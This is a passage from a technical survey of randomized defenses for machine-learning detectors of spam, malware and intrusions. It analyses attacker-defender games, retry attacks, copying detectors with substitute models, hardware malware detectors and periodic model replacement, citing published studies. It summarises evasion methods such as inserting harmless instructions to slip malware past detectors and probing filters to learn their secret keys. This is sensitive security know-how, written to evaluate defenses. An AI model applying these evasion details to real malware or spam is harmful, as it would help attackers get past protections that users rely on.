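If the defender uses A with probability p and B otherwise, the first attack succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.7p. The second succeeds with probability 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 − 0.5p. Using A more often helps the first attack and hurts the second, so the defender does best when the two success probabilities are equal. They are equal at p = 0.5, where both attacks succeed 55% of the time.

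With a random draw, a file's chance of getting through is the average of its chances against the two models. A defender who knew the second attack was coming would use A, which misses it only 30% of the time. The improvement from 80% to 55% comes entirely from the attacker not knowing which model will answer.

The third attack succeeds 75% of the time whichever model answers, so no choice of probabilities can bring the attacker's success rate below 75%. Against B alone, the attacker's best choice is still the second attack, which succeeds 80% of the time. Randomizing therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 25 without the third attack.

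The table gives ranges for the any-vote rule because the result depends on whether the files that fool A also fool B. Even at the top of each range, the any-vote rule stops at least as many attacks as the random draw. But it produces up to twice as many false alarms as the random draw, whose false-positive rate is the average of the two models' rates.

For a fair comparison, suppose each model on its own wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files and the any-vote system must also stay within 0.1% overall, which leaves each of its models a limit of 0.05%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the voting rules, the attack made for B would evade the any-vote system at most 37% of the time, still far below 55%. The attack made for both could evade it 81% of the time, slightly more often than it evades the random draw, if it fooled both models on exactly the same files. The any-vote rule is therefore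 the better choice unless the models share nearly all their weaknesses or the defender can't run both.

### Who gains from another draw

The game above lasts one round, but a spammer can send the same message again. If an input passes one draw in three, the chance that it passes at least once in five tries is

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

A fixed detector gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, but a randomized detector may not. Suppose a randomized detector passes each evasive input with probability one third on each try, while a fixed detector always passes one third of the evasive inputs and always blocks the rest. If a tester submits each input once, about 33% pass either detector. After five tries, about 87% of the inputs have passed the randomized detector at least once, but still only 33% have passed the fixed one. A tester should therefore measure the repeat evasion rate,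 which is how often the same evasive input passes over many submissions.

Resubmitting an input can also reveal to the attacker that the detector is random. With the same one-in-three input, there is an 86% chance that five answers will include both verdicts. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who sends each probe several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This raised the paper's measure of attack success by 16.7%.

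The attacker could also use thirty submissions to estimate roughly what share of the models the file fools. That estimate is much like the score that guided Xu and colleagues' search for evasive PDFs, so a defender who hides the scores but draws a new model for every query may reveal them anyway.

Repeated draws help the defender when the defender controls how often they happen. If a detector checks the same program five times, with a fresh draw each time, and stops the program as soon as one check flags it, the program gets past all five checks with probability (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. A detector built into a computer's processor could do this while the program runs. The program still has a one-in-three chance of getting past the first check, and it may do its damage before the second.

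Re-examination has the same effect on benign programs. If one model in three wrongly flags a program, five random draws have an 87% chance of flagging it at least once. As checks are repeated, the false alarm rate approaches that of an any-vote rule, which flags a program if any model does.

A defender could make retrying harder by using a secret key to choose the model based on the file's contents, so that identical files always get the same model. The attacker would then need to change something irrelevant in the file, such as a comment, for the model to be chosen again. Choosing the model based on the sender's account instead would force the attacker to open new accounts, which takes more effort. Both methods limit how many times the attacker can retry without extra effort, but they make the choice of model somewhat more predictable.

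### The same defense with and without randomness

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested defenses that add random noise to an image before classifying it. They compared these with fixed versions that reused the same noise every time. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Their argument about repeated attempts follows the calculation above. If a random defense classifies an altered image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. The fixed version is either right every time or wrong every time. The two have the same average accuracy on the first attempt, but only the random version becomes more likely to make at least one mistake as the attacker resubmits the image.

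They tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, divided the results into groups and took the vote within each group to calculate how often new noise would change the verdict. The random version was less robust than the fixed one at every group size, including the 100 copies that the original defense used. The effect was smaller with larger groups, because a vote among more copies varies less from one draw to the next.

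Lucas and colleagues also ran an attack that follows the model's gradient against random and fixed versions of three defenses. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included at least five copies. For a second defense, which uses a trained model to adjust the noisy image towards ordinary images, their robustness was nearly identical. They conclude that the protection comes from the voting and the cleaning of the image, neither of which needs fresh noise.

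The third defense, DiffPure, fits that conclusion less well. It adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. These are the shares of images that it still classified correctly under attack:

| Noise that DiffPure adds | Correct under attack |
|---|---|
| The same every time | 67% |
| Alternates between two patterns | 83% |
| New every time | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the protection remains without randomness, and that three alternating patterns worked as well as new noise every time. But the attack succeeded on 33% of images against the fixed version, compared with 12% against the randomized one. Alternating between patterns also gives different answers to repeated submissions, so it doesn't avoid the retry problem. Part of the gap between 33% and 12% may exist because the attack struggles to follow a gradient that keeps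 changing. If so, a better attack would narrow it.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a random defense also test a fixed version, because randomness can make a weak defense look strong by confusing the attack used to test it. They acknowledge earlier findings that randomness helps against query-based attacks, which many spammers and malware authors have to use. Their experiments also used noise around a single model, whereas a pool of very different malware detectors would probably disagree more from draw to draw, which would make retrying more effective.

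### MTDeep

An even draw was best in the two-model game only because of the numbers in that game. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) calculates the best probability of choosing each model for any pool of image classifiers and any list of known attacks. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to the probabilities and the attacker then responds with the most effective attack on the list. The attacker can learn the probabilities by watching the system, but still doesn't know which model will handle a given image.

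The defender also has ordinary users to think about, so MTDeep chooses the probabilities that maximise

α × (accuracy under the attacker's best attack) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on ordinary images)

where α is the share of users who are attackers. If α is 0, the system always uses the most accurate model. As α rises, it starts to spread its choices.

They trained three networks of different designs to read handwritten digits, and made one attack for each. The next table shows how often each attack caused an error. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

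| Network that answers | Attack on the first | Attack on the second | Attack on the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (convolutional) | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Second (multilayer perceptron) | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Third (recurrent) | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Equal probabilities | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| MTDeep's probabilities | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

MTDeep uses the first network 27.4% of the time, the second 6.1% and the third 66.5%. All three attacks then work equally well, as both attacks did in the two-model game. The highest error rate the attacker can cause falls from 88.4% against the best single network to 70.8%, which is still very high.

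On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, MTDeep was tested with six well-known networks against attacks that add the same pattern to every image. When every user was an attacker, MTDeep was right 42% of the time, compared with 22% for the best single network. MTDeep used only four of the six networks.

Sengupta and colleagues use a score they call differential immunity to measure how much a pool of networks could gain from switching among them. For each attack, they take the highest and lowest error rates it causes across the networks and calculate (highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1), with rates in percentage points. The pool's score is the lowest result for any attack. The digit networks score 0.29 and the photograph networks 0.34. The pool in the two-model game scores 0.63 against the first two attacks and 0.01 when the third is added.

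They then trained the digit networks on altered images and added a stronger attack. They reported an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep in this test, compared with 20% for the best single network. With the best possible probabilities, MTDeep could not do worse than 20%, because the defender could choose that network every time. The 24% seems to come from choosing networks with equal probability, which would give 23.3% by the published rates and is worse than using the best network alone. By the same rates, using the first network about 60% of the time and the second about 40% would lower the error rate to 16%. However, the rates for the stronger attack come from only 20 images.

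MTDeep's guarantee covers only the attacks on the list. Each attack in these experiments was made for one network, unlike the third attack in the two-model game, which fools both models. The attacker also faced only one random draw of a network per image.

### StratDef

Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, brought this approach to malware. They start with a large set of candidates, including ordinary models and models trained on evasive files, and score each one under different levels of attack:

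score = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

AUC measures how well a model ranks malicious files above benign ones across all thresholds. The pool is then chosen in one of two ways. "Best" takes the five highest-scoring models at each level, and "Variety" takes the highest-scoring model of each type, such as one decision tree and one neural network.

They also compare three ways to set the probabilities. The first solves a game like MTDeep's. The second ranks the models by score, with the weakest ranked 1, and divides each model's rank by the sum of the ranks. With five models, the strongest gets 5/15 of the draws and the weakest gets 1/15. The third gives every model an equal chance. The next table shows the probabilities from the first two methods for Android malware, using the "Best" pool and assuming that every input comes from the strongest attacker.

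| Model | Game | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained on evasive files | 98.6% | 33.3% |
| Random forest trained on evasive files | 0% | 26.7% |
| Decision tree with random features switched off | 1.4% | 20.0% |
| Random forest with random features switched off | 0% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary random forest | 0% | 6.7% |

In the game's solution, one model answers 986 queries out of 1,000, so an attacker can almost ignore the other. Rashid and Such acknowledge that relying on very few models makes it easier to work out how the system behaves, but they point out that using more models raises the chance of drawing a weak one.

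They assumed that the attacker had the defender's training data and knew which features the defender used. They trained four substitute models and used eleven attack methods to produce 4,608 evasive Android files and 5,640 evasive Windows files. The strongest attacker used the sets of files that had worked best against the defender's own models.

In the hardest test, where every file was evasive, StratDef caught as much as 52.6% of the Android malware and 100% of the Windows malware. Majority voting with the same pools caught at most 30% of the Android malware, an ordinary neural network 7% and an ordinary SVM 2%. But single models with enough training on evasive files also caught more than 50% of the Android malware. StratDef beat the best of them by less than three percentage points, so most of the protection seems to come from that training.

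Rashid and Such chose majority voting for the comparison because the any-vote rule had a false-positive rate of up to 25% on the Android data. They used the same simulated attacks to set the strategies and to test them, which probably makes StratDef look better than it would against unfamiliar attacks.

In a separate test, Rashid and Such trained a substitute model on StratDef's answers. Files made to evade that substitute evaded StratDef at most 19% of the time on Android and less than 1% of the time on Windows. They left query attacks to future work. They made each of their attacks on one substitute at a time, and didn't measure how often the same file would pass if an attacker kept submitting it.

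### Drawing ten scanners at a time

A defender can also choose several models at random and apply the any-vote rule to them. In *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining*, Crawford, Sun and colleagues (2021) propose choosing a few antivirus scanners at random for each batch of files. The scanners examine each file one after another until one flags it, and the file passes only if none does.

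Researchers made evasive Windows files by attacking two machine-learning detectors, MalConv and EMBER. They submitted 200 of the files to VirusTotal, recorded the verdicts of 67 scanners and calculated how often a random selection of those scanners would have caught the files. Five randomly chosen scanners would have caught 95% on average, and ten would have caught 99.5%.

Nobody had designed the files to evade these scanners, so the test gives little evidence about the value of randomness. Ten typical scanners that never changed would have done about as well on the same files. The result mainly shows that attacks on MalConv and EMBER don't carry over well to a large group of other products.

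A random selection should help more against an attacker who knows the pool, because fooling ten fixed scanners would be much easier than fooling all 67. Suppose the attacker makes a file that fools 60 of the 67. The file passes if a random group of ten includes none of the other seven, which happens about 30% of the time. With five tries and a new draw each time, it passes at least once 84% of the time, whereas running all 67 scanners would catch it every time.

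Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on the whole system could give different results. They also say that chaining increases false positives. The 200 files were all malicious, so the test that produced the 99.5% could not measure false positives.

### Drawing decision trees for each input

Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, choose at random which trees in a random forest answer. They first examined an ordinary forest of 100 trees trained on emails with 57 features. Nine features appeared in at least 80 of the trees, so an attacker would have much the same features to change even if the classifier drew a different set of trees for each email.

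During training, the method estimates how much changing each feature would help an attacker, and makes the trees less likely to use the features that help most. It then sorts the trees into groups that share as few features as possible. For each input, it draws the same number of trees from every group and takes a majority vote.

A defender can calculate the minimum protection this gives. If the system draws q trees from each group, and no feature appears in more than l groups, then changing k features can alter at most k × l × q votes. The protection therefore weakens when the groups share features. If the system draws five trees from each of ten groups, and each feature appears in only one group, changing three features can alter at most 15 of the 50 votes. An email that started with 41 votes for spam would still have at least 26, a majority.

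They tested the method on the email collection and on network connection records with 14 features. The simulated attacker first probed the detector with 50 malicious inputs, changing random features to typical benign values and noting which change finally got each input past the detector. The attacker then changed features on new inputs in the order that had worked most often.

| Test | Ordinary random forest | Yang and Chen's method |
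|---|---|---|
| Spam that passes after up to four changes | 64% | 35% |
| Network attacks that pass after up to three changes | 95% | 55% |
| Average changes needed for spam | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Average changes needed for network attacks | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Some of this improvement comes from training the trees differently. On the network data, the average number of changes was about the same with or without the random draw at the time of use, perhaps because the trees had so few features to choose from. The random draw helped more on the email data.

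Each time the attacker changed the input, a new random draw was made, so an attacker who made four changes got several chances to pass. The attacker never resubmitted an input without changing it, and stopped after the last permitted change. Someone who kept sending that final version might do considerably better. The tests also did not include a transfer attack. Yang and Chen report only that false-positive rates stayed below 10%, a limit far too loose for email. A small difference in that rate between the two methods could explain some of the gap in the table.

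### When a random draw beats every fixed rule

If the attacker faces no penalty for attacking and the defender can run every model, a fixed voting rule can always do at least as well as choosing a model at random. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches.

Let h be the probability that a randomly chosen model flags an input. An attacker who can edit a malicious input freely will lower h as far as possible, to some minimum m, and the input then passes with probability 1 − m. Suppose the defender instead calculates h for every input and flags the input if h is at least a fixed threshold τ. The same edit is still the attacker's best choice, and the input passes whenever τ is greater than m.

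If the defender picked τ at random between 0 and 1, the edit would still work with probability 1 − m, and the chance of a false alarm on a benign file would also stay the same. Drawing a model at random is therefore only as good as the average of these fixed rules, so at least one of them must match or beat it, however the defender weighs missed malware against false alarms. An even draw from A and B gives the same results as tossing a coin between the two fixed rules, any-vote and unanimity.

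*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) reports a related result for defenses that add random noise. If the noise samples are fixed in advance, the detector always gives the same answer for the same input, and with enough samples it performs nearly as well as the random original.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, seem to prove the opposite, that a random mixture can outperform any fixed classifier, but their attacker is penalized either for each input changed or for the size of the changes. Such an attacker leaves an input alone if no permitted change would fool the classifier, and moves the others only to the decision boundary or just past it. The defender can then improve by moving the boundary, but the attacker adjusts in turn, so no fixed pair of classifier and attack is stable. Without the penalty, the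 attacker may push every input as far as possible, and the defender may have no useful response.

They also show that an attack that works on every classifier is never the best attack on any one of them. The third attack in the two-model game, for example, beats each model less often than the attack made for that model does. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report 55% accuracy under attack for a random mixture, compared with 42% for a single model trained on attacks.

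Choosing a model at random can work even if the attacker knows the probabilities. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that when both sides can randomize, committing first puts the defender at essentially no disadvantage. In the two-model game with two attacks, the attacker can guarantee a 55% success rate by using the attack on A with probability 5/12. The defender can hold the attacker to that same rate by choosing each model with equal probability, even after announcing this.

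A penalty matters because the attacker incurs it even if the edit fails. In Biggio and colleagues' 2008 example, the penalty for the smaller edit was 60% of the value of a successful attack, which was enough for a random draw between two filters to deter the attacker. Suppose each filter wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate emails, with no overlap. Requiring unanimity would cause no false alarms, but the smaller edit would get through every time. The any-vote rule would also deter the attacker, but its false-positive rate would be 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the random draw.

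The smaller edit becomes worthwhile again if the attacker can resend the message without penalty. A second try raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, above the 60% needed to justify the edit.

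## Making a detector harder to copy

Attackers who can't predict which model will classify an input can still record the outputs and use them to train a substitute model. Some defenses try to prevent this by returning random outputs or by keeping the detector's features secret.

### How an attacker copies a detector

The attacker trains the substitute on inputs labelled with the detector's verdicts, including the wrong ones, because the attacker wants to exploit those mistakes. The attacker then runs both models on new inputs and measures how often they agree.

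Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, review two ways an attacker can choose inputs to submit when copying a detector. Random inputs can work, but the attacker may need ten thousand or more, and they are easy to detect because they look nothing like normal inputs. The attacker can instead train a rough substitute on a few realistic examples, move each example towards the substitute's decision boundary, submit the results to the real detector, and retrain the substitute on the labels it returns. Each round makes the substitute more accurate near the boundary, but the inputs also become less typical and so easier to notice.

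In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues copied hardware malware detectors, which look for signs of malware in a processor's activity while programs run. Each detector used one of three kinds of features: the mix of instructions, the distances between the memory addresses a program uses in succession, or counts of events such as unaligned memory accesses. They ran 3,000 malicious and 554 benign Windows programs, using 60% to train the detectors, 20% to train the copies and 20% to test the copies.

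Khasawneh and colleagues assumed an attacker who had a machine with a similar detector and saw only its verdicts, without knowing which features it used or how many instructions it examined at a time. When they trained copies with different settings, agreement with the detector was highest for the correct features and the correct window of 10,000 instructions. Keeping these settings secret therefore gave little protection, because an attacker can try the likely ones and keep the best copy. Neural-network copies disagreed with linear detectors less than 1% of the time.

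The researchers then used the copies to choose harmless instructions to add to the malware. Adding one instruction at each point where the program could branch got most malware past the linear detectors and slowed it by about 10%. Adding two got it past the neural-network detector 80% of the time. Randomly chosen instructions didn't help, so this attack needed the copy. By contrast, random additions of benign code did help against the Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested.

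Retraining the neural-network detector on this evasive malware worked only until the researchers copied and evaded the detector again. After seven rounds, the detector could no longer learn to separate malware from benign programs.

### The limit on a copy's accuracy

Suppose the defender picks filter A, B or C at random for each email. The scam email without "prize" and with a matching reply address gets flagged two times in three. The best copy always predicts that the filter will flag it, so it is wrong a third of the time. More training data wouldn't help, because the result depends on a random choice that isn't available to the copy.

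If a share v of the draws flag an input, the best copy is wrong on that input with probability

min(v, 1 − v)

and the average over all inputs is the lowest error rate that any copy can reach.

Vorobeychik and Li proved in 2014 that if a defender can learn a fixed classifier efficiently, an attacker can also copy it efficiently, and as accurately as they like. A more complicated classifier may take more queries to copy, but complexity alone can't prevent copying. If the defender picks at random among several classifiers, the attacker's copy will still have some error no matter how many answers they collect.

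If the defender uses two detectors equally often, a copy's minimum error is half the rate at which the detectors disagree. For example, Khasawneh and colleagues consider two detectors that are wrong on 10% and 20% of inputs, and put the copy's minimum error between 15% and 40%. This seems too high. Those detectors must disagree on between 10% and 30% of inputs, and a copy that always matches one of them is wrong on half of these, or 5% to 15% of all inputs.

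A random mix of detectors is easier to copy when the detectors are accurate, because they rarely disagree. Two detectors that are each wrong on 1% of inputs disagree on at most 2%, so a copy can agree with their random mix 99% of the time. Khasawneh and colleagues suggest using several simple, less accurate detectors instead of one very accurate one, but these catch less malware when nobody is trying to evade them.

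The theorem assumes that the attacker can collect as many answers as they need, on the same kind of inputs the copy will face, and considers the right features and types of model. It also assumes that the defender's models and probabilities don't change. An attacker with few queries may do worse than the theorem's limit. The theorem measures errors on ordinary inputs, so it may understate how often the models disagree on evasive ones.

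### Why a rough copy may be enough

An attacker can use an imperfect copy of the detector to identify inputs that every model in the pool passes. Suppose the models all agree on 70 of 100 inputs and split evenly on each of the other 30. The best copy matches the detector's answers 85% of the time, and all of its errors fall on the 30 inputs that the attacker should avoid anyway.

Attackers can resubmit their probes to find the inputs on which the models disagree. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, the defender ran 50 models and chose each verdict at random in proportion to their votes. This lowered the attack's success by an average of 22.9% over five datasets. But once the attacker resubmitted each probe, its success was only 5.1% lower than against an ensemble with fixed answers.

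Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender's best policy depends on the attacker's aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts with a particular malicious input and wants to change it as little as possible. The defender should use every classifier equally often, even if some are less accurate. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker will accept any input that passes, and the defender usually does best not to randomize at all. One likely reason is that such an attacker can look for inputs that pass every classifier, so randomizing lowers accuracy and adds little protection.

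A criminal with one ransomware program to disguise is closer to the targeted attacker, while a spammer willing to use any of a thousand templates is closer to the indiscriminate one. Neither policy resembles the uneven mixture that Rashid and Such calculated for Android malware, but their game used a fixed list of attacks, whereas Vorobeychik and Li's attacker learns from the detector's outputs.

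### Switching between hardware detectors

To make copying harder, Khasawneh and colleagues built RHMD, which switches at random among several detectors while a program runs. They began with two detectors that used different kinds of features and then added a third. They also trained versions that examined 5,000 instructions at a time instead of 10,000, which brought the largest pool to six.

The attacker trained copies on each kind of feature separately and on all of them together. The copies became less accurate as the pool grew more varied. With six detectors, the researchers measured a minimum copying error of about 25%, whereas a copy of a fixed detector could reach zero. Malware they modified using these copies was much less able to evade detection, and the more varied pools resisted it better.

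RHMD uses its detectors equally often, so when it is not under attack, its accuracy is the average of theirs, which is lower than the best detector's. Adding three detectors to an open-source processor increased its area by only 1.72% and its power use by only 0.78%. Detectors that use the same features with different window lengths can share most of their circuits.

Khasawneh and colleagues also average the verdicts over many windows to classify programs more accurately. Malware then has to look harmless for much of its running time to evade detection. But averaging removes much of the randomness. A run of 15 million instructions contains 1,500 windows of 10,000, and random switching would typically change the share of flagged windows by little more than one percentage point from run to run. An attacker who copied the final decision instead of the individual verdicts would be copying something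 close to a fixed ensemble.

The researchers also acknowledged that an attacker who knows all the detectors can add instructions that beat each one in turn. They confirmed that this works, though the extra instructions slow the malware down. They left such attackers out of their threat model and suggested that a defender could regularly draw a new pool from a larger set of features and window lengths.

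### Randomness from a lowered voltage

In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) proposed a way to randomize a single hardware detector. To show why it needed protection, they first copied an ordinary neural-network detector with less than 1% error. Adding one instruction to each block of a malicious program's code cut detection from about 92% to 24%.

The defense in *Stochastic-HMDs* lowers the processor's voltage while the detector runs. Signals then travel more slowly, and the processor sometimes reads the result of a multiplication before the circuit has finished. On the Intel processor in the paper's later version, multiplication errors began once the voltage was between 103 and 145 millivolts below normal, depending on the numbers multiplied, while additions were unaffected. The wrong bits varied from run to run, so the same program could get different scores.

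Islam and colleagues measured a time overhead of about 4 times when they added noise in software with ordinary pseudo-random numbers, and about 62 times with a hardware random-number generator. Lowering the voltage instead reduced power use by about 15%.

The researchers tested the defense on 3,000 malicious and 600 benign programs. They simulated the faults in software, using the pattern they had measured on the processor, and chose an error rate of 10%, which lowered the detector's accuracy by about two percentage points. The table shows how well three types of copy worked when trained on the attacker's own set of programs. "Noisy" means the detector with simulated faults.

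| Type of copy | Agrees with ordinary detector | Agrees with noisy detector | Evasive malware passes ordinary detector | Evasive malware passes noisy detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99% | 75.5% | 81.2% | 4.17% |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 71% | 70.5% | 4.32% |
| Decision tree | 92% | 68% | 31.25% | 5.81% |

A model's agreement with the ordinary detector is a poor guide to how often malware made using that model evades detection. Logistic regression and the decision tree agreed with the detector equally often, but malware made using logistic regression evaded it more than twice as often as malware made using the tree. This may be because a decision tree has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

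The noisy detector resisted copying very well, but a better copying method might change that. In the 2021 version, the ordinary detector was 92.7% accurate, so the noisy one should be about 91% accurate. An attacker could ignore the noisy detector's answers and train on the programs' true labels instead. If the resulting detector were 90% accurate, it would agree with the noisy one at least 81% of the time on the same mix of programs, which is more often than any copy in the table did. The noise therefore seems to have interfered with training these copies, as well as limiting how accurate a copy could be.

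When the attacker had the defender's training programs, the neural-network copy's agreement with the detector rose to 86%, yet only 5.85% of the evasive malware made using the copy got past the detector. This suggests that better agreement alone wouldn't be enough for evasion. However, that copy also learned from the detector's noisy answers. Islam and colleagues didn't test attackers who use the true labels or who submit each program several times and record the most common verdict.

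They also report that the noisy detector caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that RHMD's six-detector version missed. The defense would need careful setup on real machines, because the faults vary with the processor and its temperature. The lower voltage could also crash other software, so the defender has to apply it only while the detector runs or give the detector its own processor core. The defender must also prevent malware from changing the voltage, because malware could otherwise turn the defense off.

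### Secret and randomly hidden features

Some intrusion detectors use a fixed secret instead of random answers. Anagram, which Wang, Parekh and Stolfo introduced in 2006, looks for byte sequences that are rare in normal network traffic. It can divide each payload according to a secret random pattern and check the parts separately. An attacker can pad a payload until it looks normal as a whole, but doesn't know where to put the padding to make each part look normal.

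KIDS, a detector that Mrdovic and Drazenovic proposed in 2010, splits payloads into "words" at certain byte values and keeps those values secret as its key. An attacker without the key can't tell which words a payload will be split into. The key can be any subset of the 256 possible byte values, so there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, far too many to guess.

But Tapiador and colleagues later showed that an attacker who can submit requests and see how KIDS responds can recover the key with few queries. The attacker can work out separately whether each byte value belongs to the key, so the task is much closer to answering 256 yes/no questions than to guessing the whole key at once.

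Random feature nullification, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2017, sets a different random selection of features to zero each time the detector processes an input, both during training and in use. Suppose a detector flags Android apps that score 5 or more, and a malicious app scores 6. The attacker adds two pieces of benign code that each lower the score by one point, so the app scores 4 and passes. If the detector ignores one of the additions, the score goes back to 5 and the detector flags the app. But the method can also hide evidence that the app is malicious. If the detector instead ignores a suspicious permission worth 3 points, the score falls to 1.

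Miller and colleagues also point out that in malware data, zero usually means a feature is absent, so setting an absent feature to zero changes nothing. They suggest recording present features as 1 and absent ones as −1, so that setting either to zero changes its value. They also warn that methods of this kind may sacrifice accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist attacks.

A defender can also leave some useful features out of the detector. Attackers then can't learn that these features matter, however much they probe it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* tested this by removing a random half of the features. It also trained 50 models that could use all the features, and counted the successful attacks that got between 25% and 75% of those models' votes, the range that Smutz and Stavrou treated as uncertain.

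On a collection of phishing and legitimate web pages, 99% of attacks evaded the detector with or without the hidden features. But with them, the share of successful attacks that fell in the uncertain range rose from 19% to 56%, so a defender would have had a much better chance of noticing them. The hidden features also lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%. On data for telling people from bots by their mouse movements, the share of successful attacks in the uncertain range rose only from 0.2% to 7.5%.

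The same experiments show that a strict detector can reveal too much to an attacker. On artificial data with ten features, a model that accepted only inputs very close to known legitimate ones let through 4% of attacks, while an ordinary two-class model let through 99%. But none of the attacks that passed the strict model fell in the uncertain range, compared with 28% for the two-class model. To pass the strict model, the attacker had to imitate legitimate inputs in every respect, which left the defender little to detect.

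Hidden features stop being useful if attackers imitate them for other reasons. Someone who knows what phishing pages usually look like could guess many of these features without probing the detector. The defender also has to be careful when blocking inputs based on hidden features, since attackers could learn from those blocks.

### The argument from huge numbers

Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that switching between classifiers makes a detector almost impossible to copy because the attacker would have to guess the right combination of features. Their features are performance counters, which record events in the processor such as cache misses. A Raspberry Pi 3 has 20 counters and can read up to four at a time, so a defender could train classifiers on 6,195 different sets. The defender can then use any two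 or more of those classifiers, which gives about 7.6 × 10¹⁸⁶⁴ combinations. They conclude that an attacker's chance of guessing the right one is about 1 in 10¹⁸⁶⁴.

However, the attacker only needs a program that gets past whichever classifier is used, which doesn't require guessing the combination, and many different programs might work. Many combinations are also nearly equivalent to the attacker. For example, the counters for processor cycles, instructions and cache references rise and fall together, so a change that fools a classifier using one of them may well fool a classifier using another. As with KIDS, an attacker who gets feedback can also test parts of the secret without knowing the rest.

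The defender also can't use most of these combinations, because few sets of counters make good classifiers. When Kuruvila and colleagues went from two neural networks to five, accuracy on evasive malware fell from 75.98% to 65.5%. Using the best network every other time raised accuracy to 71.5% but made the choice of network more predictable. They recommend two classifiers and used two in their main tests.

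In one of those tests, the attacker ran extra code alongside 50 malicious programs to raise two particular counts. This cut a single neural network's detection rate from 72.1% to about 51%. Switching between two networks that used other sets of counters raised it to 73.2%, but the better of the two would probably have done at least as well on its own, so the result doesn't show that switching helped. The attacker also kept targeting the same two counts and didn't try to copy the new detector or adapt to it.

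### Adding noise to the weights

A defender can also randomize a single linear model by slightly changing its weights for each query. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed such a method for support vector machines in 2014. They drew each classifier from a distribution with a large variance, aiming to make copying harder with little loss of accuracy.

Filter A shows why a small amount of noise may not achieve much. Suppose the defender adds noise to the points for each feature each time the filter scores an email, and the noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a point. The scam email without "prize" and with a matching reply address still has three features and scores 4 on average, so its total stays below the threshold of 5 about 88% of the time. Writing the subject line in lower case as well would lower the average to 3, and the email would then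 pass more than 99% of the time.

The spammer can also approximate the original weights by training a copy on many noisy verdicts, because the random changes tend to cancel out. More noise would slow this down and force the spammer to make larger edits, but it would also cause more false positives. Even with half a point of noise, the filter would flag a legitimate email with those three features 12% of the time, whereas the original filter would always let it through.

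## Replacing models over time

If a detector draws at random from the same ten models for a year, an attacker has a year to find an input that evades all of them. A defender can shorten that time by replacing the models. How much this helps depends on how often the defender replaces them and on the carry-over rate, the share of inputs that evaded the old model and still evade its replacement.

### What triggers a replacement

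The simplest trigger for replacing a model is a fixed schedule, such as every Monday. The replacement happens whether or not anyone is attacking, so attackers can't infer from it whether the defender has noticed them. But a spammer whose working template fails every Monday will soon learn the schedule. They can then start probing on Monday morning and send the main campaign as soon as a new template gets through. Varying the dates makes this harder to plan.

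The defender can instead replace a model after it has answered a set number of queries, which limits how much anyone can learn from it. But on a busy service, nearly all queries come from ordinary users. A mail provider that handles ten million messages a day would reach a limit of 1,000 queries in under nine seconds. For a model to last a week, the limit would have to be 70 million queries. A spammer's 500 probes would hardly affect when that limit was reached, so the model would be replaced much as it would be on a fixed schedule. On a quiet service, an attacker can use up the limit on purpose, and Rashid and Such later found that the attacker may be able to work out what the limit is. A query limit also does nothing against an attacker who builds a substitute model from leaked training data.

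Replacing a model when the defender detects an attack avoids unnecessary changes, but the attacker may infer from a sudden change that the attack was detected. The attacker can try one method at a time to learn which ones trigger a replacement. They could also send easily detected attacks on purpose to keep the defender busy training new models. A successful evasion may never trigger a replacement, because the detector has labelled the input benign, so the defender has to find out some other way, such as from a user's complaint.

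*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes this as a reactive arms race where each side learns from the other's past moves. It recommends that designers also simulate likely attacks before they deploy a system. For a defender who replaces models, that would include testing each new model on every known evasive input before deploying it.

### Morphence and its query limit

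*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes an image classifier that replaces its models after a set number of queries. It starts with one accurate base model and makes ten copies, adding small random changes to the weights of each. These changes tend to reduce accuracy, so Morphence retrains each copy on its own altered version of the training images, for example with the images shifted or rotated. If a copy's accuracy doesn't recover, Morphence tries again with smaller changes to the weights. It then also trains some of the copies on evasive images.

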